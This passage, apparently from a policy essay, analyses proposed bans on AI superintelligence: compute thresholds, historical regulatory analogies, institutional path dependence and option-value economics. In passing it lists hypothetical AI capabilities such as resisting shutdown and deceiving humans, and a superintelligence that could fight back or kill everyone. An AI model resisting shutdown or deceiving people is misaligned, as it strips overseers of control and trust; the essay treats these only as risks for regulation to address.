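Trump's order has further complicated the vocabulary by defining "Super Intelligence" to include everything in the 2020 definition of AI, which is broad enough to cover a spam filter. According to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the executive branch will not acknowledge the older term where it can avoid it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations "We will only encourage superintelligence" the day before Sanders introduced his ban. The order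 does not affect the bill, which defines its own terms. But if Congress adopts the president's vocabulary, American law could use nearly the same name for a spam filter and for a machine capable of overthrowing the government.

Definitions could also spread abroad. British lawmakers have proposed their own ban, and the campaign group ControlAI told Pinsent Masons, a law firm, that it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. If governments agreed on one wording, their common rule would be easier to enforce but much harder to change.

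### How compute thresholds age

The bill's pause relies on a threshold of 10^25 operations, which avoids arguments about what "most domains" means. European legislators chose the same figure for the EU's AI Act in 2023, when hardly any model had reached it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained at the scale of 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold that once covered one or two exceptional projects would then cover the ordinary products of dozens of companies.

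The same line also becomes too loose as training methods improve. If the gain is threefold a year, the rate that MIRI's draft cites, a developer who stays under a fixed limit can do after one year what used to take three times as much computing, after two years nine times as much, and after three years 27 times as much. At sixfold a year, the three-year factor is 216.

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the computing needed to match a well-known image classifier had halved every 16 months since 2012, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found a halving every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. Their uncertainty range was five to 14 months, equivalent to gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,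 guessed in January 2025 that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year.

| Gain per year | Basis | Gain after three years | Operations needed in 2029 to match a 10^25 run in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Hernandez and Brown, image models | 5 times | 2 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | Close to Ho and colleagues, language models | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 4 times | Amodei's guess | 64 times | 1.6 × 10^23 |
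| 6 times | Just above the top of Ho and colleagues' range | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^22 |

If training efficiency triples every year, a developer could match today's 10^25 run in 2029 while staying below even the much stricter 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The three-year figures may overstate the problem for small models, though. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. They concluded that progress on small models had been far slower than people assumed. But the measurements stop in 2023, and AI now helps researchers look for better training methods.

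Training is also only part of what makes a system capable. Companies now improve models by letting them reason for longer before they answer, which uses computing power after training ends. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute alone would have rated GPT-4.5 as more capable.

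Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), pointing out that a company can estimate the computing before training starts and that outsiders can check it. They recommend a threshold as a first filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look. Occasional mistakes are tolerable in a filter because the closer look will correct them. The Sanders-Casar pause would stop work on everything above the threshold before anyone had examined it.

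### Supersonic flight

An older law, the American ban on supersonic flight, shows how much harm this kind of ageing can do. In 1964 the American government flew jets over Oklahoma City for six months to find out whether people would put up with sonic booms. The jets made 1,253 booms, and about a quarter of the residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a ban in 1970 and in 1973 issued a rule forbidding civil aircraft to fly faster than sound over land without special permission.

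The public complained about noise, but the FAA limited speed. In 1973 this made no difference, because every supersonic aircraft was loud. Designers later found ways to fly faster than sound with less noise. In 2003 NASA and Northrop Grumman reshaped the nose of a fighter jet and measured a softer boom on the ground. In January 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom below, by flying high enough for the atmosphere to bend the shock waves upwards. NASA's X-59, which first flew that October, is meant to make a thump about as loud as a car door closing in the distance.

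The speed limit banned supersonic airliners over the United States no matter how quiet they were. Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond argued in *Make America Boom Again* (2016) that this removed the incentive to develop a quiet one. In June 2025 Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the speed limit within 180 days and gave it two years to complete a noise standard.

Nobody has a reliable figure for what the rule cost. Pan Am and TWA had dropped their plans to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the FAA issued the ban, and oil prices rose sharply that autumn. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated in 2018 that new supersonic airliners would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as ordinary ones. The ban may have suppressed an industry that would have stayed small in any case. The 52 years it took to correct the rule are more worrying, because the FAA could have rewritten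 it at any time without a vote in Congress.

### Genetically modified organisms

The European Union's 2001 directive defines a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material people have altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Such organisms need a long safety assessment before anyone can grow or sell them. The directive exempts mutagenesis, the decades-old practice of causing random mutations with radiation or chemicals. The legislators had in mind the genetic engineering of the 1990s, which typically moved genes from one species to another.

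CRISPR, a tool for making precise cuts in DNA, arrived in 2012. It let breeders switch off one gene without adding anything foreign, and the result might be identical to a natural mutation. A French farmers' union and its allies asked the courts whether plants altered with newer methods were exempt from the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms. In July 2018, in case C-528/16, the European Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. A plant with one deliberate edit now needed the full assessment, while a plant with thousands of random mutations from radiation did not.

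Some environmental groups and organic farmers agreed with the court because the directive was meant to require caution about techniques with no track record. Many plant scientists thought the ruling was absurd. In a 2011 industry survey, the consultancy Phillips McDougall had estimated that bringing one genetically modified crop trait to market cost $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory work. These are worldwide figures for older techniques, and they come from companies that wanted lighter regulation. Even a fraction of that sum would deter a university or small seed company from bringing a gene-edited bean to market.

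The European Commission proposed a law in 2023 that would treat plants with a limited number of edits much like conventional ones. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a version in December 2025, seven years after the ruling and 24 after the directive. The new rules cover only plants, so the 2001 definition still governs gene-edited animals and microbes.

The directive let the Commission update several technical annexes as science advanced, but not the annex that lists which techniques count. The legislators had allowed for new facts about risk, but hadn't expected a new technique to make the definition obsolete.

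### The 14-day limit

The 14-day limit on embryo research is much more encouraging for supporters of an early ban. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for no more than 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, the first sign of the body's layout, appears at about that point, and afterwards an embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and at least a dozen countries eventually did the same.

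When the 14-day limit on growing human embryos became law, scientists could keep an embryo alive outside the womb for only about a week. They first came near the limit in 2016, when teams led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou in New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and then stopped because of the rule. The ban had therefore held back almost no research in its first 26 years as law.

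The 14-day limit also helped research survive. In February 1985 a bill to outlaw embryo research passed its second reading in the House of Commons by 238 votes to 66, though it never became law. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue up to 14 days. Scientists had campaigned hard in between, so the limit wasn't the only reason for the change. But it gave nervous politicians something definite to support and the public a promise that anyone could understand.

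The 14-day rule on embryo research began to hold scientists back once they could keep embryos alive that long in the lab. Many miscarriages and birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks of development, which researchers can't study under the rule. In 2024 the British fertility regulator recommended extending the limit to 28 days, but only Parliament can change it. Scientists can also build embryo-like structures from stem cells, without fertilisation, and it's unclear how a rule that counts days from fertilisation should apply to them.

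The 14-day limit on embryo research is defined by a count of days and a visible biological event, which mean the same today as they did in 1984. Nobody knows which visible event would mark the approach of superintelligence. The embryo limit also left research in the first 13 days unrestricted. A ban on superintelligence itself would likewise leave the earlier steps unrestricted, but a ban on its precursors would not.

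### Whether a law needs to define superintelligence at all

Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, debated a ban on superintelligence with Dean Ball in a recording that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball's main objection was that a ban would need a statutory definition, and that any definition would end up banning things we want.

He asked listeners to imagine a system that had solved the open problems of mathematics, compressed decades of scientific progress into years, sped up AI research, and become a better lawyer and programmer than anyone alive. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without the dangers that worry Tegmark. Yet almost any legal definition of superintelligence would include it. He feared that in practice legislators would pick a future model, perhaps two generations ahead, and declare it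 too frightening to build.

Tegmark replied that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. In his view, Congress should list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or causing the overthrow of the government, and companies should have to show independent experts that their systems are unlikely to cause them. He compared this to drug regulators, who he said weigh the evidence on benefits and side effects rather than forbidding particular ingredients, and didn't need a special rule against drugs like thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. He wrongly said that thalidomide had injured over 100,000 American babies. The total was roughly 10,000 worldwide, and very few of them were American because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety, a fact that helps his case.

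The aviation rule supports Tegmark too. A limit on noise, the actual harm, would have allowed quiet supersonic aircraft without an amendment. Harms are also easier to describe in advance than technologies. People in 2040 will still know what it means to overthrow a government, though they may train AI very differently.

Ball objected that Tegmark had replaced the ban with a licensing system. He said that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for specific assurances about turbines, alloys and procedures, not for proof that a plane will never crash. AI systems are so general that nobody knows what the equivalent assurances would be. He also expected the list of harms to grow. Once a regulator could block a system for causing catastrophe, people whose jobs were at risk would want it to block systems for causing unemployment.

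Tegmark's approach still requires someone to define which systems need approval. He suggested those that "plausible experts think could cause harm", a phrase at least as open to interpretation as "most domains". But mistakes would be easier to correct under his rule, because a company with a useful but alarming product could present evidence and ask for approval, whereas under a badly defined ban it could only wait for Congress to change the law.

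A lawyer's post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), criticizes a different kind of harm-based rule, one that forbids only AI that leads to human extinction. Such a law can't apply until everyone is dead. Tegmark's version avoids this objection because companies would have to make their case beforehand. The lawyer prefers precise limits on dangerous capabilities, modelled on nuclear agreements that ban explosive tests of any size, single out 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium for special attention, and limit missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

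The nuclear numbers are less firm than they look. Inspectors use the figures for plutonium and uranium to plan their checks, and countries may own far more. In 1995 the physicist Thomas Cochran and his colleague Christopher Paine argued that a skilled designer could make a bomb with about a kilogram of plutonium, but the inspectors kept their figure of 8 kilograms. Still, there is a physical minimum amount of plutonium that will explode, and nobody has found a comparable minimum for computing. The post's suggested capabilities also include systematic deception, which is as hard to define as "deceive humans" in the bill's list of precursors.

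### Remedies and their limits

A legislator could try to write a definition that updates itself. Tax law already adjusts many sums for inflation every year, and a compute threshold could also fall by a fixed factor each year. If the law divided a limit of 10^25 operations by three each year, the limit would be 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. But if training efficiency had improved only 1.7 times a year, that limit would be more than five times stricter than intended, and if it had improved sixfold a year, the limit would be eight times too lax.

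People who want a threshold disagree about whether it should rise or fall over time. A threshold meant to keep anyone from building a system above a certain level of danger has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced developers has to rise as their training runs grow. Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that covered any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Such a threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but it would let smaller developers reach today's frontier without anyone checking.

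Congress could instead let an agency change the definition. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to amend its threshold unless the Parliament or the member states object. American drug law goes further by letting the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug by order when it poses an imminent hazard. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), even though violators face criminal penalties. Chemists invent new drugs faster than Congress can pass laws against them, so the comparison with AI is fair.

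The tests in S. 2938 apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but according to Congress Docket the change would need congressional approval. Congress would not have to draft an amendment, but it would still have to vote. Until Congress approved a change, anyone who put a covered system on the market without cooperating would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill's text on congress.wiki also defines "developer" broadly, including a person who owns or substantially modifies a covered system.

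An agency that can update a rule may still leave it alone. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to review every two years, from the end of 2020, whether it could relax the ban on supersonic flight. The ban was still in place when Trump ordered its repeal. An official who relaxes a rule takes the blame if something goes wrong, but few people notice the aircraft that go unbuilt if the rule stays.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, so the law lapses if nobody acts. The testing programme in S. 2938 would expire after seven years. That is a long time for a compute threshold, because a threefold gain each year compounds to 2,187 times over seven years. A shorter term would keep the threshold more current but create more chances for the law to lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had a ten-year limit and expired on 30 September 2025, as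 Congress was failing to agree on a budget, although few legislators had wanted it to end. They revived it six weeks later.

A compromise is to let the threshold expire every two years while the ban stays in force, so that Congress has to review the threshold without reopening the debate over the ban. But any expiry date weakens the public promise that made the 14-day limit useful. In 1990, a limit due to expire in 1997 would have done less to reassure the MPs who feared where embryo research would lead.

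## Institutions designed before the risk is understood

A badly designed agency is harder to correct than a bad legal definition, which Congress can fix by amending a sentence. By the time anyone notices the mistake, the agency has a staff, a budget and people outside who depend on it. The founders of an agency to prevent superintelligence would have to guess what the danger will look like.

### Why the first design lasts

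The political scientist Paul Pierson explained in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) why early choices can matter more than later ones. He calls a process path dependent when each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. He illustrated this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first four draws happen to be red, the urn holds five red balls and one black, and the expected share of red stays at five-sixths however many draws follow. The thousandth draw can move the share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

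A new agency's early decisions about hiring and paperwork shape its later development. An AI regulator founded in 2027 would recruit people who know how to test large language models, and write forms that ask how much computing power a company has used. Companies would hire staff to complete the forms, and law firms would sell advice about them. If the danger later came from swarms of small, cheap models, the officials would have the wrong skills, and everyone who had mastered the forms would have a reason to defend them.

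Pierson thought politics was more prone than markets to keeping outdated arrangements. A firm with an outdated product loses customers, but an agency with an outdated mission may keep its budget for decades. Politicians also deliberately make institutions hard to change, to bind their successors. People who fear superintelligence want a ban to bind future politicians in this way, but it would also protect its designers' mistakes.

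The Department of Homeland Security, the newest cabinet department, took its priorities from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress created it in response the following year and moved the federal disaster agency, FEMA, into it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for local emergency crews went to programmes that focused explicitly on terrorism. That August, Hurricane Katrina killed more than a thousand people. The department's focus on terrorism was only one of many causes of the poor response. Congress did reorganise FEMA, but not until the year after the hurricane.

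### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting until the danger is clear has its own problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentioned a British royal commission from the early days of motoring that thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Parliament could have shaped the motor industry almost as it liked then, but it had no way to foresee smog.

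A ban on superintelligence would be an extreme case of early control. Because no superintelligence exists, no company sells one and no customer relies on one, so a ban has few direct opponents. But nobody has observed how one behaves either. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that controlling this technology late could be impossible, not just difficult, because a superintelligence might kill everyone before they could correct anything.

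Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose errors they could discover quickly and correct easily. He did not conclude that they should wait, and an early agency can meet his standard if it would be easy enough to redirect.

Ball has a related worry, although he put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent in an interview recorded in September 2025 with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He objects to committing early because "regulation invites path dependency". Nobody knows, for example, whether future systems will learn on the job by keeping far more text in view or by continually updating their own parameters, and he thinks these would need completely different kinds of oversight. A regulator can test a model with fixed parameters before release and then rely on the result, but if the parameters change every day, the model in use will soon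 differ from the one it approved.

Ball does accept some early rules. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after a new generation of models that reason at length impressed him. He favours early action against well-defined threats, such as quantum computers that could break today's encryption. He would also protect whistleblowers and require companies to be open about their safety work, since both would help in almost any future.

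### The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence

The Sanders-Casar bill would create a sixteenth cabinet department. Sanders and Casar want it to monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence. Stan reports that once the department's rules were in place, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from it. This would be in addition to the approval for each model. According to Tom's Guide, a company that broke the law could lose its authorisation to operate.

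An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. The board could correct misunderstandings of the danger if the department listened. But many people who know the most advanced systems well have worked for the companies that build them, and experts without such ties might depend on the department for access to those systems.

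The department would license AI companies and search for banned superintelligence. If nobody can build superintelligence, it would spend nearly all its time licensing ordinary AI companies. Its founding law would still define it as the enforcer of a permanent ban, and its officials would have little reason to tell Congress that the superintelligence they were hired to prevent looked impossible.

Its duty to supervise the destruction of forbidden systems raises another difficulty besides the danger of confronting a machine that can fight back. Somebody has to hold the system until it is destroyed. Violators could forfeit intellectual property, which normally goes to the government, so the federal government might come to own the most dangerous software in the country. Its scientists could argue, with some justification, that they needed to study the software before it was destroyed.

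After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their stocks of the virus or handed them over, until only one American and one Russian laboratory officially held any. The organisation's member states planned to destroy the remaining stocks at the end of 1993, then in June 1999. They postponed it both times, partly because researchers wanted the virus for work on vaccines and drugs, and the two laboratories still have it.

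AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) records another proposal for a department, a House bill of the same name introduced on 15 June with no co-sponsors. If Congress creates a department, the committees that oversee it and the companies that hold its charters will probably make it hard to replace with a better one.

### Monopoly and misuse

Ball fears that a ban would produce a monopoly. In the debate that Shapira recorded, Ball argued that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and that researchers have to build at least big parts of it and test them in a confined setting. A ban that lasts until scientists agree on safety would therefore need an exception for the scientists. Governments would grant the exception to a sanctioned group, perhaps a global cartel, and nobody else could lawfully work on the most powerful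 technology in the world.

The argument applies to a conditional ban like the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Sanders-Casar ban is unconditional, so it needs no sanctioned group, although a government that kept forfeited systems could become one.

A monopoly is also possible without a ban. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the Defense Production Act, an American law on supplies for national defence, allows the president to control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the government took over the necessary computing resources for its own project, private companies could not carry out the largest training runs, even though no law forbade them. Lawyers dispute that the act allows this, and experts disagree about how likely such a project is.

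Private companies could also become too powerful. Ball told Wiblin that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us", and that open-source models, which anyone can run and adapt, might spread power more widely. He allows that open-source AI might also turn out to be terrible. But a ban on advanced models would probably hurt open-source developers most, because they cannot control what others do with a model once they publish it. The ban could therefore strengthen the large companies, whose power Sanders also wants to limit.

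A licensing system like the one Tegmark wants is less open to this criticism because any company could apply, though few could afford the tests.

Ball also fears, as he told Tegmark, that people whose jobs are at risk would use the agency as a "cudgel" against useful technology. As evidence, he cited to Wiblin laws that block AI mental health services, rules on screenwriting and fights over copyright. Illinois, for instance, barred AI from providing therapy in August 2025, and the state department that already licenses therapists enforces the law. Such cases show that professions want protection and can get it without a new regulator, so a federal department would give them one more way to get it.

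Sanders has given Ball some reason for concern. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that his December speech covered harm to jobs and health as well as to humanity's future, and that he had earlier proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. A secretary who shared his views might see slowing job losses as part of the role.

The law would give that secretary less discretion than Ball suggests. The department's duties, as Sanders and Casar summarise them, concern dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a company could challenge an attempt to extend those duties to unemployment. But the same judges could also stop the department from applying an outdated law to a new danger.

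Capture can also come from the industry. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. The largest AI companies already employ lawyers and safety staff who could win a charter, which a new rival might not have. Ball shares this worry and expects pressure on the regulator from both the companies and the people they threaten.

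### The International Seabed Authority

The United Nations once designed an agency for an industry that did not exist. In the 1970s many governments and mining companies expected ships to start collecting manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper and cobalt, from the deep ocean floor. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared these minerals the common heritage of mankind and provided for an International Seabed Authority to manage them. The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners would have to share their technology with the Enterprise, and a ceiling on seabed production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

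Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention because of these rules, and most other rich countries stayed out too. Metal prices stayed too low for deep-sea mining to be profitable. In 1994, shortly before the convention took effect, governments agreed on a rewritten version that dropped the production ceiling and compulsory sharing of technology, and required the Enterprise to begin through joint ventures. The correction took 12 years, but it came before any company had mined commercially. Almost nobody except the Authority's planners had built anything around the old rules, so the mistake did little damage.

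The new version did not settle the matter. The Authority has issued about 30 contracts to explore the seabed, but it still needs a mining code before commercial mining can proceed in an orderly way, and its council has to adopt the code by consensus. The founders argued mainly over how to share the profits. Governments now argue more about damage to deep-sea life, and about 40 of them want a pause or moratorium. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish the code, but the deadline passed in July 2023 without one.

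In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law that predates the convention. A subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days. In January 2026 the American government let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit in a single application, and the firm applied again. The Authority's council took up its draft code in March 2026 and again left it unfinished.

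Nobody mined the deep sea commercially under the Authority in its first three decades, so opponents of mining may regard the deadlock as a success. Low prices probably did more to prevent mining than the rules did, and the Authority had little power to stop the United States once an American president wanted the minerals. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence would be just as vulnerable if the United States or China changed its mind.

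### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

America's nuclear rules developed around one version of a technology that already existed. Most early commercial reactors were cooled with ordinary water, a design the navy had developed for submarines. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued general design criteria for water-cooled plants. Congress split the agency in 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited the criteria. Another NRC rule limits how hot the metal tubes around the fuel may get in an accident. Some newer designs have no such tubes because their fuel is in coated pebbles, cooled with helium or molten salt.

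In his debate with Ball, Tegmark gave nuclear power as an example of regulation that lets engineers use any design, provided the company shows that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. The NRC uses a similar figure as a benchmark, but it also has detailed requirements written for water-cooled reactors. Developers of other types had to work out which rules applied, propose substitutes and ask for exemptions. Even NuScale, whose small reactor is water-cooled, says it spent more than $500 million getting its design through the process.

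In January 2019 Congress gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. The staff's 2023 draft was about 1,200 pages long, and developers complained that it would be more burdensome than the rules it was meant to improve on. The commissioners ordered changes and published a revised proposal in October 2024. They issued the final rule, known as Part 53, in the spring of 2026, ahead of the deadline but seven years after Congress asked for it. Companies can still choose the older rules.

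The older rules hindered other reactor designs but did not prohibit them. In December 2023 the NRC allowed Kairos Power to build a test reactor in Tennessee cooled with molten salt, a little over two years after the company applied. High construction costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged new reactors of every kind, so nobody can say how many the rules prevented. The case still supports Pierson's account, because engineers, inspectors and utilities had trained on water-cooled plants, and few of them gained anything from rules for other designs.

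### The case for starting early

An existing agency can respond to a danger its founders never imagined. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Thalidomide did not exist yet, but the requirement applied to new drugs in general, and the Food and Drug Administration had staff who knew how to enforce it. Frances Kelsey, one of its reviewers, could therefore hold up thalidomide in the early 1960s. But the legislators of 1938 had seen drugs kill people, whereas an agency against superintelligence would begin without any comparable cases.

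Skills also take time to build. The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute published its first test results on leading models in May 2024, 13 months after the taskforce was announced, and it was a small organisation with strong political backing. A government that waited for an emergency before hiring anyone might spend the first year of the emergency learning how to test the systems.

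Young bodies can change direction quickly too. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, to study criminal misuse, and not to work on bias or free speech. In June the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute, which also dated from November 2023, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary gave it a mission that stressed national security, foreign AI systems and the protection of American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

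The redirected institutes remained useful. Ball, a critic of premature regulation, led the writing of America's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan assigned CAISI, which the previous administration had set up early, to test leading models for national security risks.

However, the changes don't show that young agencies learn from evidence. The American change followed an election rather than any discovery about AI, and the British one came as governments were talking less about safety and more about growth. Ministers can redirect an institute away from the real danger as easily as towards it.

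### What made these bodies rigid or adaptable

The table sets the founding design of each body beside its first major revision.

| Body | What the founding design assumed | Who had to agree to change it | From founding design to major revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority | Mining would soon produce profits to share | Governments, by negotiating a new agreement | 12 years (1982 to 1994) |
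| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactors would be water-cooled | The commissioners, after Congress told them to act | 51 years (1975 to 2026) |
| British AI institute | AI safety included social harms such as bias | Ministers | 15 months (2023 to 2025) |
| American AI institute | Safety should be the main focus | The commerce secretary | 19 months (2023 to 2025) |

How hard these institutions were to change depended on more than their age. The Seabed Authority was easier to reform in 1994 than it is now because it had no contractors then and few countries had anything to lose. The NRC had the legal power to rewrite its rules at any time, but the industry it knew best did not need new ones. Neither AI institute could forbid anything, so no company had rearranged its business around their decisions, and a minister could change their work with an announcement.

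The Department of Artificial Intelligence would meet these standards only in part. Its safety rules would be fairly easy to revise, at least on paper, because the department would write them. But the parts that depend most on guesswork (the permanent ban, the definition of superintelligence and the list of precursor characteristics) would be in the statute, where only Congress could change them. The charters would also give a group of companies an interest in preserving the system, starting in its first years.

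A body that tests and reports would be safer to create early, because a wrong guess would waste money and staff time without stopping anyone's work. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, the Great American AI Act would formally establish CAISI within the Department of Commerce. That legal basis would make it harder for the next commerce secretary to close the centre or repurpose it. It could also make the centre harder to redirect if it were testing for the wrong thing, unless Congress fixed only its duty to test and publish and let its scientists choose the tests.

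## The value of keeping the choice open

People will probably know much more about superintelligence in ten years than they do now, which could give them reason to revise a ban. Rigid definitions and agencies would then do more harm. A ban could also stop people from gaining that knowledge or from acting on it. Half a century ago, economists studying wild land worked out how to value that kind of loss.

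### Decisions that nobody can undo

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop or preserve land when its future value is uncertain. A government that leaves a valley alone can still dam it later, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. They concluded that people who expect to learn more should be slower to take an irreversible step than the average costs and benefits suggest. Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

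Suppose a landowner can clear a forest for farming. The farm would earn 30 in the first period and 100 in the second. The forest earns nothing in the first period. In the second it will be worth 200 if scientists find something valuable in it and 20 if they don't, with equal chances. Clearing now is worth 130, and keeping the forest for good is worth 110 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors clearing.

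An owner who waits one period can keep the forest if it is worth 200, or clear it and get 100 if it is worth 20. Waiting is therefore worth 150 on average, more than either alternative.

In symbols, let f be the second-period value of the forest, g the second-period value of the farm, and E the average over everything that might happen:

- Waiting and learning is worth E[max(f, g)], which is 150.
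- Waiting without learning is worth max(E[f], E[g]), which is 110.

The difference, 40, is the quasi-option value. It is never negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it.

Finance has a similar concept, which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made popular. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes the two. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is what someone gains by being able to wait, compared with having to choose now or never. For the forest, that gain is 150 minus 130, or 20. Both values lead to the same decision, but people who quote a policy's "option value" may mean different amounts.

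Traeger also shows how to correct the ordinary rule. The owner should clear the forest now only if the net benefit of doing so exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to clear it later without new information. Here the net benefit is 20 (130 minus 110), the quasi-option value is 40 and the last term is zero, so the owner should wait.

Delay gains nothing if waiting cannot resolve the uncertainty, according to the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people care a great deal about keeping their consumption steady over time. The effect may also be small. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value mattered much less to the decision than correctly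 estimating the forest's ordinary benefits.

### Building, waiting and banning

Building a superintelligence that kills everyone would be irreversible and would end every other option, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. A ban is also hard to reverse, though much less so, and it gives up only one option. The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy, where acting early may waste money a government can't recover, and waiting may allow warming it can't undo. Option value therefore doesn't automatically favour either side.

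Suppose a safe superintelligence would bring a benefit of 100, an unsafe one would do harm of 1,000, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the system is safe. The expected value of building it now is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120. Suppose developers can instead spend one period finding out whether it is safe, and build it only if it is. If a benefit one period later counts for 0.9 of the same benefit today, the expected value of learning first is 0.9 × 0.8 × 100, or 72.

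A permanent ban is worth 0, since it prevents both the gain and the loss. A conditional prohibition is worth 36 if it halves the chance of learning, which it could easily do. The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires both scientific consensus and public support. If a safe system had a 70 per cent chance of winning each, independently, it would have a 49 per cent chance of winning both.

All these figures assume that somebody can build the system. If q is again the chance that anyone ever can, each figure becomes q times as large.

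| Policy | q = 100% | q = 50% | q = 10% | q = 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −120 | −60 | −12 | 0 |
| Learn first, build only if safe | 72 | 36 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Conditional prohibition that halves the chance of learning | 36 | 18 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The option to build a safe system has value unless q is exactly zero. When q is 10 per cent, a permanent ban loses 7.2 compared with careful learning, on top of its fixed cost. A low probability of superintelligence reduces this loss but does not eliminate it.

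Without a ban, however, companies may not take the time to learn carefully. Let c be the chance that some company would build the system at once. Ignoring q, no ban is then worth 72 − 192c. A permanent ban beats that if c is above 37.5 per cent, and the conditional prohibition beats it if c is above about 19 per cent. People who expect companies to test patiently should therefore prefer no ban to either, but those who expect a reckless race should prefer even the permanent ban to no ban.

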